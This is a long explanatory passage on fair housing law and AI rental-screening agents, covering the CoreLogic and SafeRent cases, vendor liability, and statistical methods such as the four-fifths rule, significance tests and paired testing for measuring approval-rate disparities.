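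One claim in that case failed partly because there was no practice to challenge. Carmen Arroyo, the court-appointed conservator of her disabled son Mikhail, asked the vendor, CoreLogic, for a copy of his screening report. Staff told her to send a power of attorney, which Mikhail was legally unable to grant. She argued that CoreLogic's policy of requiring one discriminated against disabled people. But under CoreLogic's written guide, staff were supposed to take unusual cases to a supervisor, and the court ruled that one employee's departure from the written policy is not a policy. Arroyo also could not show an effect on a group, because no other conservator had ever asked CoreLogic for a file. The court noted that a single incident may still support a claim of disparate treatment.

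An agent makes many small choices that no written guide covers, such as asking an applicant for a fourth bank statement for no clear reason. One such request is an incident, but if the agent makes it of 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants with similar files, a plaintiff could reasonably call that a practice, even though nobody wrote it down. Running the agent on many files could reveal this tendency, while reading the vendor's documents would not.

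### What counts as the practice in an agent

A plaintiff could aim at any of several parts of an agent, or at all of them together.

| Part | A practice the plaintiff might name | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Doubting pay stubs from small employers | Vendor, or the AI company that supplies the model |
| Vendor's instructions | Closing incomplete files after seven days | Vendor |
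| Record sources | Counting eviction cases that a court dismissed | Vendor and its data suppliers |
| Landlord's settings | Requiring income of three times the rent | Landlord |
| Whole agent | Turning people away on the agent's decision | Vendor and landlord |

Plaintiffs will find it easiest to name the whole agent as the policy they are challenging, and two trial courts have let them begin that way. In a Massachusetts suit over a tenant score, Judge Angel Kelley (2023), in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, accepted "the provision and use" of the score as a specific policy and left for later the question of which inputs caused any disparity. In a California suit over hiring software, the court provisionally treated the use of the vendor's AI recommendation system as one unified policy, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for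 Discrimination Claim*.

Both were early rulings, issued before the plaintiffs had proved anything. Once the vendor has handed over its records, a court may well expect the plaintiff to identify the part responsible. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The Fair Housing Act has no such clause. Even if a court applied the same rule to housing, a vendor could often answer that the parts of its agent are separable, because it can change one part and rerun the agent.

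### What a test has to hold fixed

That kind of rerun is also how a vendor can find the cause of a disparity. Suppose it puts the same old applications through five versions of an agent. (The figures are invented.)

| Version | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Income minimum cut from 3 to 2.5 times the rent | 84% | 68% | 16 |
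| Dismissed eviction cases ignored | 82% | 70% | 12 |
| Fourteen days to finish a file instead of seven | 81% | 64% | 17 |
| Different language model | 80% | 61% | 19 |

Ignoring dismissed eviction cases narrows the gap most, by eight points, so a plaintiff who had these results would probably challenge the practice of counting dismissed cases first. The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the applications, the model version, the vendor's instructions, the landlord's other settings, and the date of the records. Eviction databases change, and the effect of a case disappearing between two runs could be mistaken for an effect of the new setting. The vendor should also run the unchanged version twice, since a language model can treat the same file differently each time. If the gap moves by a point between identical runs, the last row of the table does not show an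 effect.

The four reductions add up to 16 points, not 20. Some applicants fail two rules, so the agent still rejects them when the vendor relaxes only one. A vendor that changes parts one at a time will miss some of the disparity, so it should also test changing several together.

To test the agent as a whole, the vendor has to set every part to the value a landlord will use. This is hard for a vendor with hundreds of customers. A test with an income minimum of three times the rent is a poor guide to the results for a landlord who requires two and a half times, so a careful landlord would ask for a test on its own settings. If the landlord's staff review the agent's recommendations, a test without them measures only the recommendations, which may differ from the denials.

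### The Arroyos' application

Knowing which practice caused a disparity does not settle who is liable for it. Liability was the main issue in the *CoreLogic* case, where the Arroyos' other claim concerned a criminal-record check.

Mikhail Arroyo suffered a brain injury in July 2015 and could no longer walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and his mother asked to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace Windham, the Connecticut complex where she already lived. The manager, WinnResidential, ran more than 120,000 apartments nationwide. It screened Mikhail with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-records product.

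CrimSAFE, which the trial court described in detail in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), filters criminal records. CoreLogic sorts the records into 36 categories. For each category, the landlord enters how many years back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges, and CrimSAFE reports only the records within those limits. CoreLogic also sold an unfiltered check. In one pool of applicants, the unfiltered check found records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6%.

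For Mikhail, CrimSAFE returned the words "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and follow the landlord's own policies. The on-site manager could not open the record because WinnResidential allowed only senior managers to see it. An executive explained that leasing staff might let their commissions influence the decision. The on-site manager told Arroyo that WinnResidential had denied the application and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

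The record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident, and it had not led to a conviction. Three weeks before the denial, HUD had issued guidance that a landlord could not justify a policy of excluding people for arrests without convictions, and CoreLogic had emailed its customers about it. Arroyo did not learn of the charge until December. She got it withdrawn in April 2017, and WinnResidential accepted Mikhail that June, ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission. WinnResidential and ArtSpace then agreed to pay $50,000 to settle. In its answer to the commission, WinnResidential had admitted that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record and trusted the vendor's results.

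### The trial ruling

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They argued that CrimSAFE itself had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. They had some good evidence that landlords relied on it to decide whether to accept applicants. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic had promised to relieve staff "from the burden of interpreting criminal search results" and to deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision". When landlords asked for advice, its account managers told them what other customers had chosen. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided whether an applicant qualified.

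In July 2023, after a ten-day trial, the district court ruled that CoreLogic had only a "tenuous" connection to the denial, because landlords controlled who saw the records, which records counted, how staff reviewed them, and whom to accept. The court found that much of the marketing that used "decline" was older and conflicted with newer material, and that CoreLogic's staff told landlords the choice of settings was theirs. The regional manager remembered little, and a more senior executive contradicted him. The court compared CoreLogic to a county that had failed to stop a city's discriminatory rezoning. An appeals court had found the county's part too tenuous for liability, and CoreLogic had even less power over WinnResidential than the county had over the city.

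### The Second Circuit's decision

On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit rejected the district court's treatment of the case as a question of whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all. The Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for a prohibited reason and exempts no class of defendant, so a vendor cannot avoid the Act simply because it is not the landlord. Courts had already considered claims under the Act against insurers, banks, real estate agents and local governments.

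CoreLogic still won, because Arroyo had not proved proximate cause, which the court treated as part of the prima facie case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), it is not enough that a defendant could foresee the harm. The plaintiff must show a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury, and liability generally stops at the first step in the chain of events. What followed CoreLogic's supply of CrimSAFE was a series of choices by WinnResidential. Besides writing its own screening policies, the landlord decided:

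1. which records CrimSAFE would look for, and how far back;
2. which employees could open the full record;
3. what message would appear on the report and in any rejection letter;
4. whether to investigate further, and whether to send the letter;
5. whether to approve or deny the application.

Arroyo replied that CoreLogic had made housing harder to get, and that it could have prevented the harm by refusing to report old records or charges without convictions. The court answered that many actors make housing harder to get, and that the Act does not provide a remedy against all of them. Federal law also allows screening companies to report charges less than seven years old. In the court's view, making CoreLogic liable for passing on lawful information would extend liability well beyond the first step in the chain of causation.

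She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a vice president fired an employee because he believed a biased supervisor's false complaints. The Supreme Court held that the company could be liable even though the supervisor had not made the final decision. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had influenced WinnResidential in a similar way. The Second Circuit said the theory applies when the decision-maker uses no independent judgment and acts as "a mere conduit" for someone else. But WinnResidential had chosen which records mattered and had been told by CoreLogic to apply its own policies. Even if those policies had an unlawful effect, they "did not originate with CoreLogic".

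The weakest part of this reasoning is how much weight it gives the landlord's powers, whether or not anyone used them. Neither court described a senior manager opening Mikhail's record before the on-site manager turned him down. For the Arroyos, the message on the screen was in practice the decision. The court's answer is still convincing for a filter like CrimSAFE, which flagged Mikhail only because WinnResidential had asked it to search for that kind of record. It would be less convincing for software whose criteria the landlord can't see or change.

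An appeals court reviews a trial judge's finding on proximate cause only for clear error, so another judge could find the vendor of a different product responsible based on the evidence in that case, and that finding could be upheld. The Second Circuit also reversed the Arroyos' one victory at trial, a small award under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over access to Mikhail's report, because Arroyo had never sent a conservatorship certificate with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her to.

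### Who can sue before the agent turns anyone away

The Second Circuit also ruled that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue. The group had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and changing its training. Under earlier Second Circuit precedent, that spending could have counted as an injury. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose a defendant's actions. The group tried to withdraw its claims five months after the appeal hearing, but the court refused and ruled on standing. That ruling also ended the claim about Black applicants, because the Arroyos are Hispanic.

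This limits who can use a vendor's test results. If a fair housing group in the Second Circuit challenged the seven-day limit in the invented Carter case before any denials, it would now have to show both the predictable effect and the agent's interference with the group's own work. The Supreme Court still allows suits on that basis by groups like the one in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), where a landlord's false information had impaired the group's counseling and referral service.

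A group that places tenants may still have standing to sue. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a plaintiff in the Massachusetts suit, had helped 29 voucher holders look for homes in a year and said that low scores forced it to spend extra time on each rejected client. Kelley found that sufficient in 2023. The Supreme Court has since tightened the law, but the agency's losses are more like those in *Havens* than the Connecticut group's are.

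### How strong the link to the disparity must be

*Inclusive Communities* requires "robust causality" between the practice and the disparity, which is separate from the proximate cause that connects the defendant to the denial. The appeals courts disagree about how much this requirement adds. The Second Circuit noted the split in a footnote but did not need to resolve it. Its earlier decisions treat "robust causality" as confirming that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause. The Ninth Circuit requires proof, beyond statistics, that the challenged policy "and not some other factor or policy" produced the disparity. Decisions from the Eighth and Eleventh Circuits also emphasize the requirement, as does the Fifth Circuit, which applies a more demanding test.

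A test like the one above, which changes one part of the agent at a time, would therefore help a plaintiff in Los Angeles or Houston more than a single pair of approval rates would. In those courts, a vendor that tests only the overall result may also find it harder to show that the landlord's income rule, not its own model, is to blame.

### *Louis v. SafeRent*

SafeRent was formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Six days after the company won the Connecticut trial, Kelley refused to dismiss fair housing claims against it in Massachusetts.

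That suit was about the SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that the company calculates from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, evictions and similar records. The plaintiffs included Mary Louis, the renter whose references could not outweigh her score, and Monica Douglas, who said another landlord had rejected her for the same reason. Both are Black women with housing vouchers. Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent, but the score did not account for vouchers. After the management company, Metropolitan, turned her down, she rented an apartment in an area with more crime for $200 more a month.

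According to the complaint, landlords picked a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated it, could not change the formula, and relied on the score alone. SafeRent advertised the score as a way to "automate human judgment". Kelley reasoned that, if all this was true, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision to approve or reject", even though the landlord sets the cut-off. The federal government had supported the plaintiffs on this point, arguing that the Act covers screening companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

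SafeRent and Metropolitan also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on how many Black and Hispanic applicants landlords actually rejected. The plaintiffs relied instead on national median credit scores, which were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley accepted the inference that using a score built largely on credit history would predictably lead to more rejections of Black and Hispanic applicants. She did not require the plaintiffs to know how much weight SafeRent gave each factor, because the company kept that secret.

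She also wrote that it was irrelevant that SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind those credit scores, because it had chosen to rely on the scores. *Griggs* supports her reasoning, since Duke Power had not caused the gap in high school graduation rates either.

Kelley distinguished the Connecticut ruling in a footnote. The Connecticut judge had heard evidence at a trial, while Kelley had to assume that the complaint was true, and the two cases concerned different products. The second difference is probably more important, because a CrimSAFE customer chose every criterion, while a SafeRent Score customer chose one number on a scale it did not understand. But SafeRent would have had a counterargument at trial. Douglas's landlord reversed its decision after she appealed, so at least one landlord did not treat the score as final.

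### The settlement

The case never reached trial. In March 2024 the plaintiffs filed a *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) in which SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million and denied any wrongdoing. Up to $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The rest was for administrative costs, awards of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas, and payments to voucher holders whom landlords in Massachusetts had denied because of their scores. Kelley gave final approval on November 20, 2024, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

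SafeRent also agreed to change its products for five years. Landlords who use its "affordable" scoring model no longer get a score or a recommendation based on one. Those who use its "market" or "no-credit" models get a score only if they certify that the applicant is not using a voucher. When SafeRent doesn't provide a score, it may still send the underlying records for the landlord to evaluate. This makes the product more like CrimSAFE, so the settlement may have strengthened SafeRent's argument that landlords make the decisions.

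During the five years, SafeRent can give landlords a revised score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or a similar organization that both sides accept, has found it valid for those tenants. Another company's tenant score needs validation by an organization that both sides accept. The agreement applies these requirements during the five years, although Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which also represented the plaintiffs, described them as applying to scores used "after five years".

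The agreement does not define "valid", so it sets no required level of accuracy and no maximum difference in approval rates. It also exempts ordinary credit scores such as FICO from the clause, and SafeRent may pass these on if it names the source. Landlords can therefore still see a score based on the credit history that the plaintiffs objected to, whether or not it predicts how well voucher holders pay their rent.

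### *Mobley v. Workday*

The California suit takes another route to the vendor. Derek Mobley alleges that hiring software from Workday screened him out of jobs because of his race, age and disability. Federal employment laws apply to employers and their agents, so he had to explain why a software company fell into either group. (An "agent" in this legal sense is someone who acts for another, whether or not any AI is involved.)

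In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* but let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the main passage. Employers had allegedly handed over traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants, and the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

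A housing plaintiff doesn't need an agency theory to sue a vendor under the Fair Housing Act, at least in the Second Circuit, because the Act exempts no one. But the California court's distinction is close to the one that decided *CoreLogic*. CrimSAFE mechanically applied the landlord's criteria, while Workday's software allegedly did more than apply the employer's.

The courts differ more on how far customers' own choices matter. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her reasoning that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave its recommendations. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she also said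 a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. In *CoreLogic*, by contrast, the outcome depended on what the customer did with the result. But Lin was only deciding whether applicants could proceed together, and Workday can raise the differences between employers again later.

The case was ongoing in the summer of 2026. Workday had argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected the argument in March. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers that order much less significant than the press coverage suggested. Lin let claims under California law proceed in June, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. On July 6 she refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age question,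 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday is the employers' agent.

### Applying *CoreLogic* to an agent that decides

No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on software that decides rental applications by itself, so the analysis below is an inference from *CoreLogic*, which binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Anyone relying on *CoreLogic* should look for newer decisions and check whether the Second Circuit has reheard the case or the Supreme Court has agreed to hear it.

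The table applies the five choices that WinnResidential made to a filter, a score with a recommendation, and an agent that decides.

| Choice | Filter | Score with a recommendation | Agent that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records count | Landlord | Vendor designs the score; landlord sets the cut-off | Landlord writes criteria; vendor controls how the agent applies them |
| Who sees the full record | Landlord | Landlord may see the records but not the formula | Depends on the product |
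| What the message says | Landlord | Vendor reports accept, decline or conditional | Mostly the agent |
| Whether to follow up | Landlord | Landlord | Agent, with staff for exceptions |
| Whether to approve | Landlord | Landlord, at least formally | Agent in most cases |
| Did the vendor proximately cause the denial? | Probably not | Depends on whether landlords use their own judgment | Probably, if the vendor designed the challenged practice |

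The condition in the last cell matters because an agent can also carry out a landlord's own policy. If a landlord using Two Dots' "Approve" package requires income of three times the rent and the agent does the arithmetic correctly, the vendor did not create the policy and could fairly compare itself to CoreLogic. The comparison fails if the disparity comes from something the vendor designed, such as how the agent judges an explanation for a gap in employment. No one at the landlord made that choice, and the agent's judgment can lead to a denial without anyone there acting.

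In Carter's case, the answer would depend on who chose the seven-day limit. If the vendor imposed it on every customer, Carter has a strong argument that the vendor directly caused the denial. If the landlord picked seven days from a menu, the limit resembles a lookback period in CrimSAFE, and the landlord is the more likely defendant. The case is harder if the limit was a default that the landlord could have changed but never looked at. *CoreLogic* helps the vendor, because the court stressed what the landlord could control. But CoreLogic had required each new customer to enter its own settings, so a landlord that leaves a vendor's default in place has made much less of a choice than CoreLogic's customers did.

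A vendor might try to protect itself with a contract stating that the landlord makes all decisions, or with a button that lets staff override the agent. CoreLogic had such a contract, and it helped because the training, the default messages and the product were consistent with it. A vendor that advertises "No manual review, ever", as Findigs does, would find the same clause harder to rely on. An override button is better evidence if staff use it, because reversing, say, one denial in ten after reading the files shows that they are exercising judgment. If they have never reversed a denial, a plaintiff can argue that the landlord is "a mere conduit" for the vendor's policy. But the Second Circuit took that phrase from cases about intentional bias, and it has not said whether the theory can succeed when no one intended to discriminate.

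A landlord that hands the decision over can still be liable. Kelley let Louis's claims against both Metropolitan and SafeRent proceed, because using the score and selling it both counted as practices. If a landlord gives up all five choices, the vendor may become a second defendant, but the landlord would still have to justify its decision to use the agent.

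## Measuring a disparity before the agent is used

The first step in a disparate impact case is usually to compare approval rates, whether the plaintiff sues the vendor or the landlord, as Cen, Karthik and colleagues explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025). A vendor can make the same comparison before release. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can change completely depending on whose applications the vendor uses.

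### Running the test

The vendor first needs a pool of applications. Past applications to the landlord's own buildings are usually best, because they contain the real mix of incomes, debts and court records. Invented applications are cheaper and raise fewer privacy problems, but someone has to decide how many of the invented Black applicants have an eviction record, and that decision can determine the result before the test is run.

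Old applications work better for testing a filter or a score than for testing an agent that asks questions, because each file contains only the answers to questions a leasing clerk asked at the time. If the agent asks for a fourth bank statement, the tester must either let it decide without one or have a person or a second program play the applicant. In Denise Carter's invented case, the disparity came from how long employers took to send pay records, so a simulated applicant who answers every message within a minute would never reveal it.

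The vendor then runs the agent on the whole pool, with the landlord's settings and any staff review, and records the final decisions. The vendor should define beforehand what counts as an approval. An agent that approves both groups at the same rate may still require a double deposit from more of the Black applicants, so the vendor needs to compare unconditional approvals separately.

The vendor then groups the applicants by race or another protected trait, calculates each group's approval rate, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

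### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If an agent approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 60/80, or 0.75.

The best-known threshold for this ratio comes from employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule (EEOC, 1978), the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements might apply to AI hiring tools.

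EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official answers from the agencies, illustrates the four-fifths rule with an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Divided by the white rate, the other three rates give ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the result for American Indians falls below four-fifths. The agencies called four-fifths a "rule of thumb" that helps them concentrate on serious discrepancies, and said it "is not intended as a legal definition".

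One reason for that caution is that when few people fail, the ratio of passing rates can be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than another. In another of the agencies' examples, a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of the passing rates is 90/96, or 0.94, far above the threshold. But the agencies would still treat the rule as having an adverse impact, because it disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often.

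Carter's case has the same pattern. The seven-day limit ended the applications of 15% of Black applicants and 6% of white applicants, so 85% and 94% got past it, a ratio of 0.90. A vendor that checked only for ratios below 0.8 would have released the agent with that limit in place.

Under the EEOC answers, a person who voluntarily withdraws no longer counts as an applicant, although an employer may have to justify requirements that disproportionately discourage one group. If people give up after an agent's fourth request for documents, leaving them out of the count could hide a disparity that the agent caused. A vendor should report how many people in each group gave up, and at what point.

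### The guidelines' current status

Federal agencies are abandoning the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the guidelines were unconstitutional. The office wrote in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and push employers toward decisions based on race.

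In July 2026, when the Uniform Guidelines were still in effect, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding them, effective in January 2027. By October, the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Anyone citing the four-fifths rule, which comes from the guidelines, should check whether they are still in effect.

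Repealing the guidelines would not change housing law, because they never applied to landlords. It also would not change the employment statute, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce. Testers could keep using 0.8 as a convenient warning level, but without a federal agency's endorsement.

The Office of Legal Counsel also objected to measuring results by race. An employer often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until it studies the results by race, so in the office's view the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. That objection is stronger against what an employer might do with the results than against collecting them, because setting separate cut-offs by race would treat applicants differently and counting approvals by race does not.

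A vendor has a practical reason to hesitate to measure a disparity, since a plaintiff may obtain the results. National Law Review advises employers to keep analyzing their data but to do it through lawyers, who may be able to keep a candid self-assessment confidential. Not measuring is also risky because, under the guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer with too few workers from some group has failed to keep the required data.

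### Whether chance explains the gap

Suppose a vendor runs an agent on 800 old applications. The agent approves 420 of 600 white applicants (70%) and 116 of 200 Black applicants (58%). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 0.83, just above four-fifths.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the vendor divides it by its standard error. This measures how much the gap would vary between pools of this size if the agent really approved both groups at the same rate. The result is z:

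z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, 536 of 800, or 67%. The gap is 0.12 and its standard error is about 0.038, so z is about 3.1. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about two tests in a thousand. By convention, a result is statistically significant if that probability is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96.

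A smaller landlord has only 40 old applications. The same agent approves 21 of 30 white applicants and 5 of 10 Black applicants, so the ratio is 0.71, well below four-fifths. But z is only about 1.1. A gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in four. (With so few applicants, Fisher's exact test is more accurate than z, and it gives 28%.)

| | Larger test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
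| White applicants approved | 420 of 600 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Black applicants approved | 116 of 200 (58%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| z | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 4 to 20 points | −15 to 55 points |

The last row is the most useful. In the larger test, the data are consistent with a true gap of 4 to 20 percentage points, so there is very probably a disparity, although it could be modest. In the smaller test, the data are consistent with a very large disadvantage for Black applicants, no disadvantage, or some advantage.

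The agencies anticipated both results. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers. The official answers give the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 0.75 of the white rate, which fails the rule, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher.

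The four-fifths rule produces many false alarms in small pools. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often signaled adverse impact even though the groups did not differ. The smaller test above would have the same problem. If the agent's true approval rate were 65% for both groups, a test with 30 white and 10 Black applicants would give a ratio below 0.8 for the Black applicants about 22% of the time.

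Significance tests err in the opposite direction. According to the EEOC answers, they often miss large, real differences when the sample is small, and the agencies gave this as their reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. A vendor with only ten Black applicants needs more applications, because choosing one check over the other won't solve the problem.

### How many applications a test needs

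The sample size needed depends on the smallest gap the vendor wants to detect. The table assumes that the agent approves 70% of white applicants, that the two groups are the same size, and that the vendor wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real.

| True approval rate for Black applicants | Gap in points | Ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
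| 50% | 20 | 0.71 | about 90 |
| 56% | 14 | 0.80 | about 190 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.86 | about 360 |
| 65% | 5 | 0.93 | about 1,400 |
| 68% | 2 | 0.97 | about 8,400 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many applicants. For a landlord with 200 applications a year, a test on its own files could detect only a very large disparity. A vendor could combine files from similar landlords, and the guidelines allow evidence from similar use elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small. The reliability of the combined result depends on how similar the landlords are.

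The size of the smaller group limits the test, so a pool of 10,000 applications is a small test if only 40 come from Black applicants. Adding white applicants helps at first, but even with an unlimited number of them, the vendor would need about half as many Black applicants as the table shows.

Running each application through the agent ten times shows how consistently the agent treats those applicants. It doesn't add applicants to the sample or show whether the people in it resemble the next people to apply. Invented applications have a similar limit. A vendor can generate 100,000 per group, enough to make a gap of half a percentage point statistically significant, without learning anything more about real applicants.

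Vendors should also expect some false alarms when they test many groups and settings. At the 5% level, twenty comparisons with no real differences will produce one statistically significant result on average. A vendor should report all twenty comparisons and repeat the significant one on new applications. Reporting only the favorable comparisons would mislead a landlord.

### What housing courts look for

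Housing law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. HUD's rule assigns the burdens of proof but sets no minimum size for a disparity.

In the National Leased Housing Association's brief in *Mount Holly v. Mt. Holly Gardens Citizens in Action*, landlords' groups urged the Supreme Court to set a numerical benchmark for when a statistical disparity is enough for a prima facie case. The dispute concerned a New Jersey town's plan to demolish a neighborhood. The appeals court had compared the shares of the town's households that would lose their homes: about 23% of Black households, 32% of Hispanic households and 3% of white households. The parties settled in 2013 before the Supreme Court ruled.

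Without a benchmark, courts borrow from other areas of discrimination law. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, and many courts have used that range since. A z of 3.1 would meet that standard, but 1.1 would not. Courts disagree about whether the gap must also be large in practical terms. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an employment case about a drug test for police officers, the First Circuit held that statistical significance could be enough, even though almost all officers of every race had passed.

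At an early stage, a plaintiff may not need figures from the defendant's own applicants. In the Connecticut case against CoreLogic, the trial judge let the claim about criminal records go to trial based on national and state data on racial disparities in arrest, jail and prison rates, according to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. Judge Kelley likewise relied on national credit scores in the SafeRent case. Such data can show that a disparity is likely but can't measure its size for a particular product, as a vendor's test can.

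The parties may also disagree about whom to compare. In a New York City case, the landlord Goldfarb challenged an expert's statistics before the Second Circuit and objected that the trial court had used applicants without a rent subsidy as a comparison group. A claim also needs evidence of causation, even when the comparison is sound, and courts have dismissed housing claims early for lack of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act*.

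Since no one knows which measure a court will prefer, a vendor should report how many applicants in each group were selected and rejected, not just whether the agent passed. Anyone can then calculate the ratio of selection rates, the gap between them, the relative rate of denial and the z-score.

### The same agent with different applicants

Suppose an agent approves 90% of applicants with no adverse record, such as an eviction or a conviction, and 20% of those with one. It applies these rates regardless of race. The vendor tests it on applicants in two cities.

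| | White applicants with a record | Black applicants with a record | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 10% | 20% | 83% | 76% | 0.92 |
| Second city | 10% | 50% | 83% | 55% | 0.66 |

In the second city, half the Black applicants have a 90% chance of approval and half have a 20% chance, for an average of 55%. The agent works identically in both cities, but the ratio is well above four-fifths in one and far below it in the other. If 10% of white applicants have records, the ratio falls below four-fifths once about 34% of Black applicants do.

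A vendor that tests only in the first city could therefore give a landlord in the second a report that is accurate but no use to that landlord. It would be better to publish the approval rates for applicants with and without records. A landlord that knows what share of its applicants in each group have records could then estimate its own ratio, if those records are similar in kind to the ones in the test. If the agent treats a ten-year-old eviction more leniently than a recent one, the vendor would also need to break down the rates by the age of the eviction.

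The landlord's past conduct can also distort the pool. If it advertised "no evictions", many people with eviction records won't have applied, so the old applications will contain few such people from any group and the test will show a small gap. The guidelines have a similar warning about employers whose special recruiting programs attract an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

A defendant may suggest comparing only applicants with similar records. In this example, that would eliminate the disparity, because in both groups the agent approves 90% of people without a record and 20% of people with one. But if the plaintiff is challenging how the agent treats records, the comparison removes the effect in dispute. Adjusting for income would be reasonable if the landlord's income rule were a separate practice that nobody had challenged.

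### What a paired test measures

A paired test submits the same application twice, changing only a signal of a protected trait, such as the applicant's name. Fair housing groups have long run paired tests with people. In *Havens*, the landlord told a Black tester that there were no vacancies and told a white tester that there were.

If the vendor ran a paired test on the agent above, it would find no difference, because the Black and white versions of each application would either both have a record or both lack one, and so would have the same chance of approval. Yet in the second city the agent approves 83% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants, because records are unequally distributed between the two groups.

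A paired test checks for disparate treatment and can detect small amounts of it. Suppose the agent approves only the white-named version in 30 of 1,000 pairs and only the Black-named version in 10. The net difference is two percentage points, and z is 20/√40, or about 3.2. Reliably detecting a gap that small by comparing separate groups of Black and white applicants would take about 8,400 people in each group. Researchers have used paired tests to look for such effects in language models, with mixed results.

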